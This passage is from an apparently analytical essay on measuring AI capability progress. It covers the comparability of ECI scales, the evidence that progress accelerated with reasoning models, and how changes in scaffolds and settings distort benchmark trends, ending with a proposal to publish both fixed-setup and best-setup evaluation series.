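The two versions of ECI may be another case. Both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. On Epoch AI's version, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, so the gap between o1 and o3 is about 0.35 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. On Anthropic's version, the ratio is 0.52. A different zero and unit can't explain the difference, because they don't change such ratios. But the uncertainty intervals are a few points wide, and the models may have been run with different settings, so chance or testing conditions could explain it.

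| Claim | With a new zero and unit | If parts of the scale stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Model B scores higher than model A | Holds | Holds |
| One company reached a given model's level eight months before another | Holds | Holds |
| Progress suddenly became twice as fast on a certain date | Holds | Holds near that date, if the stretching is smooth |
| Progress was faster this year than last year | Holds | May fail |
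| The best score rises by 14 points a year | Fails | Fails |

A sudden break in the trend holds up better than a gradual acceleration when the scale is smoothly stretched. The scores just before and just after the break are nearly the same, so stretching affects both slopes equally and preserves their ratio. In a gradual acceleration, the slopes that differ are at low and high scores, so a suitable stretch can straighten the curve completely.

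Progress seems to have sped up abruptly in 2024. The best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and by 14 a year once reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best on three of four measures. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

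The ADeLe analysis found no such change, but it fitted only single straight lines, so the two findings don't really conflict. A fair comparison would fit the same set of candidate curves to the ADeLe scores.

Epoch AI tested the logarithm of time horizons, so the acceleration it found is in the rate of doubling. ECI and time horizons agree well on that rate. When ECI came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. METR's tasks have given almost the same figure. The two results aren't independent, though, because both measures rely heavily on programming, one of the areas developers have worked hardest to improve.

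### The same test every year

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to reliably detect a change in the trend. How much progress an evaluator sees may depend on what the models are allowed to use.

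In one task in the Mythos Preview system card, models rewrite a piece of code to run as fast as possible. Anthropic counts a 200-fold speed-up as eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up as 40 hours.

| Model and setup | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, standard | 252-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 190-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental | 427-fold |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399-fold |

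The setups differ in the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. A new scaffold raised Opus 4.6 from below the eight-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark, and past its successor. Scores would rise sharply from one Opus model to the next if an evaluator changed scaffolds between them, but fall if the evaluator kept the standard one. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle, and had to rerun Opus 4.6.

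Non-populational scores need the same care. In ADeLe's original tests, reasoning models could write about eight times as much per answer as ordinary ones, so part of the rise in ability over time comes from letting newer systems write more. This is legitimate if the chart compares systems with their settings included, but misleading if readers take it to show what the models could do with equal effort. Anthropic's rule of taking each model's best setting raises the same question, since a newer model may offer higher effort settings than its predecessors.

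Keeping everything fixed also has a drawback, because a prompt written for the models of 2023 may hold back those of 2026. One solution is to publish two series, one with the prompts, tools, effort and grading held constant, and another with the best setup available at the time. When the fixed setup has to change, the evaluator can run several older models under both the old and new conditions and measure the difference. Companies withdraw old models, so the evaluator has to do these runs while the models are still available.
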